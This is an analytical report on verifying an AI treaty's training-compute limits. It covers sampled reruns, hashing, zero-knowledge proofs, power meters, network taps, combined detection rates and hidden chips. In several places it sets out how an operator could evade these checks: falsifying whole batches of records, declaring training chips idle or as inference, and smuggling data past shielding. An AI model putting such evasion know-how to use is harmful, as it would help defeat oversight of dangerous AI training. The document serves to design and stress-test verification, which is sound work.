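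The reference site does 10^20 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in a day. By the rule that inspectors use for opening servers, n clean checks show with 95% confidence that the false share is below 3/n. Misdeclared computing is therefore below

(3 ÷ n) × 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP.

This equals 10^24, the treaty's limit on training, when n is about 26. The table gives the number of daily checks for each of the treaty's thresholds.

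| Misdeclared computing to rule out | Share of one day's computing | Clean checks needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (prohibited training) | 11.6% | 26 |
| 10^23 FLOP (further training of older models) | 1.16% | about 260 |
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting threshold) | 0.116% | about 2,600 |

The same number of daily checks also limits a slow violation. In 30 days the site does 30 times as much computing, but the inspectorate also makes 30 times as many checks, so the limit on the violation's total computing is still 10^24 FLOP. The slow prohibited run on 386 chips would have a 10% chance of being sampled on any one day, about 50% within a week and 95% by the time it finished. With 2,600 checks a day, the chance would reach 95% within about seven hours.

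These numbers depend partly on the records being complete, because a rerun can't reveal work the operator never declared. An operator could also exaggerate how long its work took. Inspectors could partly check this by timing the rerun on the same type of chip, but they need the network taps and power meters to check the rest.

The choice also has to be random, and the operator must have fixed its records before learning what the inspectorate will pick.

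Finally, every check of a false record has to fail. If false records passed half the time, the inspectorate would need 52 checks instead of 26. Honest records also have to pass. If rounding made one in a thousand fail, 2,600 checks a day would produce two or three false alarms, which is a good reason to prefer exact matching.

Counting each rerun request as a separate check can also overstate the chance of catching false records. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 50 batches of 64 requests, or 3,200 in total, gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. That figure assumes the false records are scattered at random. If the operator falsifies whole batches, the inspectorate has made only 50 independent checks, and its chance of catching anything is about 5%.

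For inference, the reruns themselves take very little compute. Cankaya uses an average request of 6,000 tokens, nearly all of them in the prompt, and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, that is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per request. If each of 2,600 daily checks required rerunning a whole batch of 64 requests, the total would be 2 × 10^20 FLOP a day. About 23 of the reference site's 100,000 H100s could do this at the low efficiency typical of chatbots. Imitating the chips' rounding on ordinary processors is slower, but Cankaya estimates that a few dozen such processors could still handle 3,200 requests a day.

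Checking training takes more computing because the stretches to rerun are larger. If each stretch takes 10^21 FLOP, 26 checks a day would use 0.3% of the site's computing capacity, but 2,600 would use 30%. To make 2,600 checks, the inspectorate would need to rerun single steps instead, which would bring the use back down to 0.3%.

Storing the full training state after each of 50,000 steps would take an enormous amount of disk space. The operator could instead hash the state after every step but save only every hundredth state, a combination that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider. If the inspectorate picked step 4,237, the operator would start from its checkpoint at step 4,200 and recompute the state just before the chosen step. The sealed computers would check that state against its hash and then rerun only the chosen step. The researchers estimate that hashing selected results throughout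 training would add 0.5% to 1.5% overhead to the run.

### True but not necessarily allowed

Like a matching hash, a successful rerun proves that a declaration is true, but it doesn't prove that the treaty allows the work. For example, every rerun of an honestly declared training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would succeed, even if the treaty prohibited a run that large.

For openly declared training, inspectors would check the methods as well as the total FLOP. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. Inspectors would compare the code in the sealed facility with the list.

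The harder problem is a program that its operator calls inference but that also trains. Code can be deliberately confusing, and no general method can determine what every possible program does. An inspectorate could avoid the question by approving particular models and inference programs in advance. The sealed computers would hash the weights and the software and check both against a list of approved hashes. They wouldn't need to analyze the code, because a program with a hidden training step would have a different hash from the approved version.

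Someone still has to examine each program before it goes on the list of approved programs, and companies update their inference software often. A site that rents chips to hundreds of customers, each with its own version of a model, would need a long list. The list also doesn't restrict what people do with an approved model. They could use it to generate training data for a new model, and every rerun would still succeed.

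Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose testing whether a workload is compartmentalized, which doesn't require reading its code. A compartmentalized workload splits into small, separate pieces. Each piece starts from the same fixed material, such as approved weights and software, and adds only a small input and a limited amount of computing. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training at the largest scale cannot have it, even with methods designed to pass the test.

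Rerunning a training step takes far more input data than rerunning a prompt. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes. A training step starts from the results of all the earlier steps, so its input includes the current weights and the optimizer's averages. For a model with 100 billion weights, at ten bytes or more per weight, that is at least a terabyte, or about 500,000 times as much as the prompt.

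Limiting the computation in each piece works in a similar way. If the inspectorate allowed 10^18 FLOP per piece, each could use about 800 times as much computation as the average request needs. An operator would have to split a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP into a million pieces, each passing its results to the next. To check a site, the inspectorate would pick pieces at random and have the operator show that it could reproduce each one within the limits.

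It is less clear how well this would work for the treaty, because Reuter and colleagues' argument concerns frontier training and the treaty's limits are far below that scale. Fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights may carry forward a few hundred megabytes or less, about the size of a long video that a user might legitimately upload. The inspectorate would also have to control how often the operator replaced the fixed material, because each new set of approved weights could contain the results of more training.

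### Whose computers

The computers that rerun the work have to handle the operator's most valuable secrets, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who should own these computers and where they should be located. The main arrangements differ in what each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the inspectorate relies on | What the operator risks |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's own facility | Its own building and machines | Weights, code and users' data leave the operator's control |
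| The inspectorate's machines, sealed, at the operator's site | Machines that the operator might try to tamper with | A hidden transmitter, or secrets in the results |
| The operator's machines, sealed, at its own site | Hashes, sizes and timings measured from outside | Very little |
| Machines from both sides, which must agree | Its own half of the equipment | As with the inspectorate's machines, but the operator sees every message before it leaves |
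| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematics and correct software | Possibly the model's design |

Rerunning workloads at the inspectorate's own facility, as the web draft on If Anyone Builds It proposes, makes the inspectorate's job easier because it can guard the building and the operator can't interfere. But a single theft there could expose models from every country in the treaty, and the operators couldn't watch for it. Operators would also have to send model weights, which can run to terabytes, and users' conversations across borders. This seems out of the question for military sites.

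A sealed room at the operator's site avoids the transport and lets the operator control the walls, so inspectors would have to protect their machines with cameras and seals. A hidden transmitter might get a kilobit a second through the shielding. That is far too slow to steal a large model, but it adds up to about 11 megabytes a day, enough text for several long books. The transmitter could easily send out a description of a new training method or a selection of users' messages.

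RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that could serve as a template for a rerun facility. They are designed to protect AI models from the most capable foreign states, using strictly separated sections and one-way links called data diodes. RAND says they can be built now with existing technology. A rerun facility would need the same protection and would also have to admit equipment from one of those states.

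Using only the operator's machines would remove most of the secrecy problem, but the inspectorate couldn't be sure what program those machines ran. It would have to rely on properties it could measure from outside. Compartmentalization is attractive because it depends mainly on such properties. For the treaty's low thresholds, using machines from both sides seems better, because the inspectorate could check the weights and software against its list and the operator would see everything that left the room.

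### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed facility unnecessary. The operator first commits to its model's weights, then produces a short proof that those weights and a given prompt lead to a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Software creates the proof by turning every operation in the model into equations and showing that the operator knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

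Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but creating one takes far more work than the original computation. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compiled performance figures for current systems, but they warn that these aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in security, hardware and input length.

| What the system proves | Model size (weights) | Time to create the proof | Hardware |
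|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| A complete generated text | 124 million and 270 million | One minute per 174 and 86 tokens | Server processors |
| Inference, one request at a time (vendor's figure) | 31 billion | One second per 53 tokens | One H100 |
| One step of fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 |

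The fine-tuning proofs take about a thousand times as long as the steps they verify. They also need a lot of memory, because each proof has to account for every number the model calculates during the step. Proving one step for a seven-billion-weight model used about 2.9 terabytes in total, and fitted on one chip only because the software handled the layers one after another.

An inspectorate needs zero-knowledge proofs only for its random sample, so the computation is more manageable than people often assume from such figures. At 803 seconds each, 26 proofs a day would keep a single A100 busy for less than six hours, and 2,600 would need about 24 A100s, a negligible share of the reference site's computing capacity. Larger models and longer conversations would increase the computation, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more, but the site might still be able to handle it.

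Accuracy is a more serious difficulty. Most of these systems convert the model to whole numbers or fixed decimals first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that particular operations took place. Mistakes in the equations can also let an operator prove something false.

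For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the chips' arithmetic. The operator would record hashes as it trained, rerun on its own chips any step the inspectorate chose, and prove that the results matched the hashes and the network taps. The researchers estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of training, whereas Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated a factor of about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre's group expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which leaves out much of current practice.

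Cankaya therefore makes sealed reruns plan A and zero-knowledge proofs plan B. Both could use the same taps and hashes, so starting with reruns wouldn't prevent a later switch to proofs.

### The first pilots

Amodo Design, the company that tested memory wipes, is now building a rerun system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* was published after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support such tools. It describes a pilot, under construction, that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but gives no detection rates or costs. The company is working separately on hashing packets, designing taps and analyzing power use.

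Amodo is testing its own equipment, so even a successful pilot on one rack would not show whether verification works in the hardest case, when someone is trying to defeat it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up a test on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team decides what to test and publishes the results, including the failures.

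## How the methods depend on one another and how confidence adds up

No method in Article VII is reliable enough to use alone, so an inspectorate would have to combine several. How much this helps depends on how the methods relate. Two methods are redundant if either could catch the same violation. For example, if two power meters from different makers are on the same cable and one is faulty, the inspectorate still has a true reading from the other. Methods are serial if one is worthless without the other. A rerun depends in this way on the record it tests, because repeating the work in an incomplete record reveals nothing about the work the operator left out.

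### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Complete records that the operator fixed in advance | The sample never includes the hidden work |
| Workload records | Intact network taps | The operator invents or omits traffic |
| Network taps | Cameras and seals; no other way for data to leave | Someone alters the tap or sends data around it |
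| Power meters | Cameras and seals; verified declarations to compare with the readings | The reading is false, or nobody knows what it should be |
| Workload classifiers | Sensors the operator can't alter | The label describes a forged signal |
| On-chip mechanisms | A trustworthy manufacturer; random inspections for tampering | The chip signs false reports |
| Cameras and seals | Inspectors to install and examine them | Nobody finds the traces of tampering |
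| Inspectors | Access, random selection and a team that neither side controls | Nobody can vouch for the rest |

In the longest chain of dependence, reruns depend on records, records on taps, taps on cameras and seals, and cameras and seals on inspectors. Power meters also depend on cameras and seals. Nearly every method therefore depends on the inspectors, although they can't tell what a chip is computing.

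Taps, for example, depend on many other measures. In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the taps have to be trusted or monitored, and a combination of cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, unannounced hardware inspections and physical security has to stop data from leaving by other routes. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, so the main difficulty is keeping them all working at once.

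Some of the methods depend on each other. Cameras keep an inspector's count valid between visits, and the next visit confirms that the cameras still work. Power and heat meters register undeclared work, and reruns verify the declarations needed to interpret the meter readings.

The methods can support one another without circular reasoning as long as they start from something the inspectors established themselves, such as a full count of the chips on the first visit. If the cameras and the visits both fail for a while, the inspectors have to count again.

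### Adding up redundant methods

Suppose three methods could each catch the same violation, with detection probabilities d₁, d₂ and d₃. The violation escapes only if all three miss it. If they are independent, the probability of that is

combined miss = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃).

If three methods detect 50%, 60% and 70% of violations, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. The combination would therefore detect 94% of violations, compared with 70% for the best single method.

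Independence is a strong assumption. It means that when one method misses a violation, the others are no more likely to miss it. An inspectorate that knows the three detection rates, but not how the misses overlap, can conclude only that the combined miss rate is between zero and 30%. It would be 30% if the other two methods also missed everything that the best one missed.

Methods can miss the same violations without any sabotage, because some violations are hard for every method to detect. A run on few chips, for example, uses little extra power and is less likely to appear in a random sample of reruns. Suppose half of all violations use 10,000 chips and half use 386, and two methods each catch all the large ones and none of the small ones. Each method detects 50% of violations, so the formula gives 75% for the pair, but the true figure is 50% because both miss the small ones. This matters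 for the treaty draft because its limits are low enough that a violation can be small.

False alarms add up too. If each of the three methods raises a false alarm in 3% of honest months, at least one will do so in 8.7% of honest months. The inspectorate could wait until two methods agree, which would cut false alarms to about 0.3%, but it would then detect only 65% of violations instead of 94%.

### Multiplying through a chain

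In a chain, every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the probability that a link holds if all the links above it have held.

| Link | Holds | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectors are honest and competent | 95% | 95% |
| Cameras and seals reveal any tampering | 90% | 86% |
| The taps record all the traffic | 95% | 81% |
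| The operator's records are complete | 90% | 73% |
| The reruns include a false record, and it fails | 95% | 69% |

The reruns alone score 95%, but the system that depends on them catches only 69% of violations. Extra reruns could improve only that 95%, and even perfect reruns would raise the system's detection rate only to 73%. Increasing the figure for cameras and seals from 90% to 99% would bring it to 76%. An inspectorate with money to spend should look for the weakest part of the system, which may well be something mundane.

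Confidence in compliance also multiplies across questions. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level of confidence that a verifier might consider sufficient. An inspectorate that wanted to be 90% sure of the answers to all four of their questions would need to be about 97% sure of each, if the four were independent.

### Failures that methods share

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several methods at once. One company might supply the cameras, taps and meters, and a hostile state might have compromised it. A corrupted inspection team might approve altered equipment throughout the site. If the probability of such a failure is c, and it disables everything, then

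combined miss = c + (1 − c) × (product of the individual misses).

However small the product becomes, the combined miss rate can't fall below c.

| Probability of a common-cause failure | Three methods that together miss 6% | Better methods that together miss 1% | Excellent methods that together miss 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
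| 10% | 15.4% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

With a 5% chance of a shared failure, an inspectorate that improved its methods sixtyfold would only halve its miss rate.

Any link that two chains share has the same effect. Suppose the inspectorate adds a workload classifier to the chain above, and the classifier catches half of all violations when nobody has tampered with its sensors. Those sensors depend on the same inspectors, cameras and seals, which hold 85.5% of the time. Treating the chain and the classifier as independent would give a combined detection rate of 83%, but the correct figure is 77%. Adding more methods that depend on the same inspectors, cameras and seals could not raise it above 85.5%.

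The probability c is also the hardest number to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a part wears out by watching many parts, but an operator that intends to cheat will look for a single failure that disables all the methods. Whether it finds one depends on its skill and budget, which the inspectorate doesn't know. A state can also shut out the inspectors, cameras and remote monitoring in one decision, as Iran has partly done, though the inspectorate knows when that has happened.

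Using methods from separate suppliers lowers the floor set by shared failures. If the method that detects 50% came from a separate supplier and survived the shared failure, the 10.7% in the table would drop to 8.2%. A second inspection team would also help. If a separately chosen team repeated a random fifth of all monthly visits, a corrupted first team would have a 7% chance of going a year without a repeat visit.

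Cankaya's design for MIRI follows this principle. It uses tamper-evident seals and signing keys to defend against tampering and counterfeits, but backs them up with physical monitoring, repeated computation on different hardware, and accounts of the site's resources. The trusted electronics are also kept very simple, which leaves fewer places where a shared flaw could go unnoticed.

### Turning evidence into a probability

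Detection rates tell an inspectorate how often a system would catch a violation, but after a month of monitoring it wants to know how likely it is that a violation took place. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there was a violation ÷ probability of the evidence if there wasn't).

In this example, the three methods detect 50%, 60% and 70% of violations, and each has a 3% monthly false alarm rate. The inspectorate initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is training a prohibited model, which is odds of 1 to 9. At the end of the month, only the method that detects 70% of violations has raised a flag.

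If there was a violation, the probability of this result is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. If there wasn't, it is 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.028. The first is about five times the second, so the odds of a violation rise from 1:9 to about 5:9, a probability of 36%. The flag alone would have raised the probability to 72%, but it is lower because the other two methods flagged nothing.

The table repeats the calculation for other results and other starting suspicions.

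| Result of the month | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0.07% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| The 70% method flags | 5% | 36% | 68% |
| The 60% and 70% methods both flag | 71% | 96% | 99% |

The starting suspicion is a judgment, and it can matter more than the measurements. Two governments that see the same single flag could reasonably put the chance of a violation at 5% and 68%, because one had trusted the operator and the other hadn't. Agreeing on a starting figure in advance would help, but a state is unlikely to accept a treaty that assigns it a 30% chance of cheating.

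The false alarm rate is the easiest input to measure, because the inspectorate can run its equipment at honest sites and count the false alarms. Laboratories have measured some detection rates, but mostly on one chip or one server and against disguises the researchers invented. Applying those rates to a whole data center run by a hostile state requires judgment. Assuming that the methods are independent and estimating the chance of a common-cause failure also require judgment.

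Shared causes can also produce false alarms. Suppose a software update changes how the chips use power in one honest month out of a hundred and sets off both the meters and the classifier. Two flags would then raise a 10% suspicion to only 69%, instead of 96%. Before treating agreement between methods as near-proof, an inspectorate should check whether something harmless could explain both flags.

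### A thousand chips, declared idle

The reference site shows which methods would be redundant in practice. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 chips are training a prohibited model. They fill 125 servers in about 31 racks and together do 10^18 FLOP per second, so they reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 11.6 days. The operator first declares them idle.

The main sign that the chips are in use is their power draw. They draw 1.4 megawatts, and idle servers would draw much less, so the excess might be about one megawatt. If the chips share a main switchboard, the excess is 40% of what that switchboard supplies at full load, too much for any plausible error to explain. If the operator spread them evenly over all 56 switchboards, the excess on each would be about 0.7% of full load and could easily be mistaken for noise. The inspectorate would then need meters on the servers, where a supposedly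 idle machine would be drawing up to 11 kilowatts.

How soon the alarm comes depends on when the operator reports how its chips are used. A meter registers the excess within a second, but the inspectorate can't recognize it as excess until it knows that the chips should be idle. If the operator has to declare this in advance, an alarm could follow within five minutes, when the run has done 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If the operator reports at the end of each day, the run could reach 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP before the alarm. With weekly reports it could reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit for new models but well above the limit for further training of old ones.

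Reruns can't detect the use of chips that are declared idle, because there is no declared output to repeat. External taps help little, because the chips can train for days without sending anything out of the building. A current sensor on each server would quickly show activity. An inspector who happened to walk past would notice that machines registered as idle were hot and noisy, and could have them switched off and sealed.

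### The same chips, declared as inference

Now the operator declares that the 1,000 chips are serving a chatbot. The power total matches or nearly matches the declaration, and an inspector would expect the machines to be hot. The methods that worked best in the previous case therefore provide almost no evidence here.

But the operator now has to account for the answers these chips should be producing. They should send out two million tokens a second, at the rate of 2,000 per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume. If the operator sends nothing, the taps record less traffic than it declared, and the inspectorate could notice on the day it compares the two. If the operator sends invented text instead, the traffic matches, and the inspectorate has to use the reruns to detect it.

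The false records cover 1% of the site's computing, so the inspectorate needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. At 26 checks a day, that takes 11.5 days, which is almost exactly when the run reaches 10^24 FLOP. It takes 28 hours at 260 checks a day and less than three hours at 2,600.

The answers could also be real, with only the account of which chips produced them being false. The rest of the site might have generated them by working about 1% faster than declared. The taps would then record the expected traffic, and every rerun would match. To detect this, the inspectorate would need to know the speed of the other 99,000 chips to within 1%, and no published method comes close to that precision. That might leave only workload classification, which Baker and colleagues regard as a supplement. The classifier often identifies training within seconds, but it missed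 about half of the best disguises in tests.

| Method | Declared idle | Inference, with invented answers | Inference, with real answers from other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Hot machines, at the next visit | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Cameras and seals | Nothing, unless someone changes the hardware | Same | Same |
| Power meters | About 1 MW too much, within minutes | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
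| Workload classifier | Unexpected activity, within seconds | A "training" label within a minute, or none if the disguise works | Same |
| External taps | Very little | Nothing: the volume matches | Nothing: the volume matches |
| Reruns | Nothing to repeat | A mismatch, within hours or days | Every record matches |

Taps between the chips could help in all three cases, because training chips exchange corrections, which running a chatbot doesn't require. But these taps are the most expensive kind and the furthest from ready. On-chip mechanisms would also help if both sides trusted them.

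The operator chooses which of the three cover stories to tell. If the inspectorate would catch the first 95% of the time, the second 80% and the third 50%, a well-informed operator would tell the third and be caught half the time. Power meters and reruns both appear in Article VII, but they expose different lies about this violation, so neither is redundant. Improving either one only makes the other stories more attractive.

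An operator could also give two false accounts of the chips, reporting 500 as idle and 500 as serving a chatbot. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, such as testing each part of the system against half the overall limit. To rule out 5 × 10^23 FLOP of misdeclared work each day instead of 10^24, the inspectorate would need 52 checks instead of 26. Adding those checks would be easy, but halving the energy that the meters leave unexplained would be much harder.

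### Three ways of counting the safeguards

Lists of verification methods tend to contain less redundancy than they appear to. Article VII names six groups of methods and Baker and colleagues propose six layers, but the groups and layers are different kinds of things.

A layer, as Baker and colleagues define it, is a set of similar mechanisms that together can answer all four of their questions. Each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, so a second layer is a true backup. Their first three layers use hardware:

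- security features built into the chips
- network taps, with analysis of the traffic
- power meters and similar sensors, together with reruns

The other three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

Sensors and reruns share one layer because each does half of the job. Inspectors and cameras don't count as layers in this scheme because they mainly protect the equipment. Article VII's six groups therefore amount to at most three layers. One of these, the security features in chips, isn't ready for use against a state, and inspectors have to guard the other two. The article includes none of the layers that rely on people, though other parts of the treaty draft provide for intelligence work.

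Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would probably both need a guarded set of computers to analyze their data, and someone who corrupted those computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a small, loyal team would be a problem for both. Baker and colleagues doubt that the layers based on people, or the one based on sensors, could reliably catch small-scale use of advanced models. Small training runs of the kind the treaty draft prohibits would probably also be hard for these layers to catch.

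The layers that rely on people are still the most valuable addition to Article VII, because an operator can't defeat them by tampering with equipment. Baker and colleagues also consider them the closest to ready, whereas it will probably be possible to circumvent the hardware layers until research advances a good deal.

Wasil and colleagues instead use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each method is a slice with holes and a violation gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Their ten methods are more varied than Article VII's and include satellite images, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, as well as inspections and reports from the chips. This variety is the best argument for the model, because a bribed inspector can't alter satellite images or a foreign bank's records.

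But the picture shows the methods only as backups for one another. Some also depend on others, so a weakness in one can weaken the next. Wasil and colleagues note, for instance, that inspections probably need chip activity logs. The weaknesses also aren't random, because a cheating state would look for a way to evade every method at once. Disguising a data center as another kind of industrial plant, for example, might defeat both satellite images and energy monitoring. Most of the ten methods are also better at finding data centers than at showing what the chips inside are doing. Far fewer than ten therefore help at a declared site, whose location is already known.

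For these reasons, it makes more sense to count the separate failures needed for a violation to go undetected than to count methods. If corrupting one team is enough, the system has one layer of protection, however many devices that team looks after.

### What anyone has tested together

Nobody has published a test that used inspectors, cameras, meters, taps and reruns to look for the same hidden violation. Nearly all published experiments examine one method at a time, so they can't show whether two methods miss the same violations.

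Researchers seem to agree on roughly what to build. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits discussed verification for AI treaties. They mostly settled on a minimal system in which the operator declares its workloads, devices added to the data center check them, and a guarded cluster that can send out very little data does the analysis. Plans at that point were for small demonstrations using parts already on sale. Cankaya also reports that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. This is a serious gap because China would have to trust the result.

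The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing go further. Amodo's pilot combines taps with reruns, which are neighboring links in the longest chain. It may show whether real records arrive complete enough to rerun, which can't be determined by calculation. It doesn't test redundancy, because the reruns depend on the taps.

Lucid Computing's testbed is more relevant to an inspectorate, because a red team there is trying to defeat the methods. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes a site in Sunnyvale, California, with one cabinet installed and room for more, and offers free access to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. It lists power, network and physical methods as suitable for testing there, along with practical matters such as cable paths and maintenance windows. Lucid Computing did not guarantee AI chips when it wrote the guide, but Amodo now describes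 racks of H100 servers. Neither company appears to have published results from a combined system yet.

The most useful result would be a joint miss rate, the share of violations that every method misses. The red team would hide the same set of violations from every method, and the testers would record which methods missed each one. If three methods have individual miss rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, multiplying them gives a combined miss rate of 6%, but if all three miss the same 20% of cases, the true rate is 20%. By the 3/n rule used for inspections, at least one method would have to catch each of 50 hidden violations in a row to show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 6%, and each of 300 to show that it is below 1%. The violations would also have to resemble what a state would try, which is much harder to arrange than the number of trials.

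Amodo cites as a precedent the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI equivalent, each country would install its equipment in the other's data center, and the hosts would try to hide something from it.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data center computations today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the verification technology to take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

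### Chips at undeclared sites

The calculations so far apply only to declared sites. Even perfect meters, taps and reruns at the reference site would not detect chips in an unreported building. Inspectors can tell that registered chips are missing, but not where they went, and they can't detect the absence of chips that were never registered.

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of how many chips could stay hidden. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both can audit. It estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and the United States did its part competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. The project puts an 80% chance on the true figure falling within this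 range. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the scenario, gives a single figure of 1.5% for the chips the two countries might fail to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare.

The estimate relies on the visibility of large data centers and on sales records. Most AI chips are in enormous buildings that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so a state can't easily hide them. Investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's AI chips. The evidence from large buildings is solid, but the sales records are already incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China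 through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than 300,000.

The Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips and declare them under a treaty, but American sales records couldn't show whether the declaration was complete. An omission of 100,000 chips, enough to fill the reference site, would be well within Epoch AI's margin of error.

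One percent may be a small share for the AI Futures Project's purposes, because in *Plan A* the declared projects keep advancing with about a hundred times as much computing. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's treaty draft, by contrast, would stop large training runs everywhere, so a hidden project would have no faster rivals to overtake it. The draft's limit on training is also an absolute number. *Plan A* assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The low end of the range, 0.1%, would be 200,000 of them, twice the size of the reference site. At the reference site's speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes.

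Better monitoring of declared sites doesn't reduce that number and could increase it, because a state that expects to be caught at a declared site has more reason to keep chips out of the register. The inspectorate would have to look for those chips using production records, intelligence and whistleblowers. It would also start late, because Article V gives each party 120 days to submit its register and the diversion in the AI Futures Project's estimate begins a year before the agreement.

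## From an alarm to a finding

An alarm means that a measurement looks wrong. A finding is a judgment that the operator broke the treaty, and governments may respond to it with sanctions or worse. Before making a finding, an inspectorate has to dismiss many false alarms without dismissing the real ones.

### A thousand innocent chips

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of chips that are training and 1% of chips that are not. The inspectorate applies it once to each of the reference site's 100,000 chips. If the site is honest, the classifier flags about 1,000 of them. If the slow prohibited run is under way, the classifier flags 347 of the run's 386 chips and 996 others, so 26% of the flags are correct.

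The inspectorate doesn't know which sites are cheating, though, and most probably aren't. If one site in a hundred has such a run, checking all hundred produces about 100,000 flags, and only the same 347 are genuine, or one in 289.

Continuous monitoring produces even more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor on a single H200 raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise 11,300 an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean 113 an hour. For the whole site to average one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average one every 274 years.

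The number of flags and where they occur are more informative than any single flag. If the errors were independent, an honest site would usually have between about 970 and 1,030 flags, so 1,343 would be nearly impossible by chance. The extra flags would also be concentrated in the hidden run's 48 servers, nearly all of which would have at least three of their eight chips flagged. Chance alone would flag that many in fewer than one honest server, on average, across the site. However, chips in one server usually run the same program, so an unusual but honest program can set off all eight. A software update that raised the error rate from 1% to 1.34% would produce the same total as the hidden run.

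Combining evidence over time also reduces false alarms. The power tracker that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute window, or about three false alarms per meter per day. They therefore keep a running score that starts at 1. For each window, they find p, the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and multiply the score by 1 ÷ (2√p). A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while a typical honest window, with a p of 0.5, reduces it by about 30%. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. In theory, at most one honest site in a thousand would ever set it off, however long the monitoring lasted. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest days set it off.

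The drawback of this test is delay. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13% no matter how long they ran.

### One flag or two

Suppose the inspectorate adds a second method that also flags 1% of innocent chips but catches only 80% of those that are training. The table compares three rules, assuming the two methods' errors are independent.

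| Rule for acting | Innocent chips flagged | Training chips flagged, of 386 | Genuine share, run under way | Genuine share, one site in 100 cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either method flags | 1,982 | 378 | 16% | 0.19% |
| The classifier flags | 996 | 347 | 26% | 0.35% |
| Both methods flag | 10 | 278 | 97% | 22% |

Requiring both methods to agree removes 99% of the classifier's false flags, but it also discards some correct ones. If the methods miss chips at random, 278 flagged chips are still plenty to expose the run. But an operator would probably use the same disguise on every chip, so each method would tend to catch the whole run or none of it. In that case, acting on a flag from either method would miss 2% of runs, acting on the classifier alone would miss 10%, and requiring both would miss 28%.

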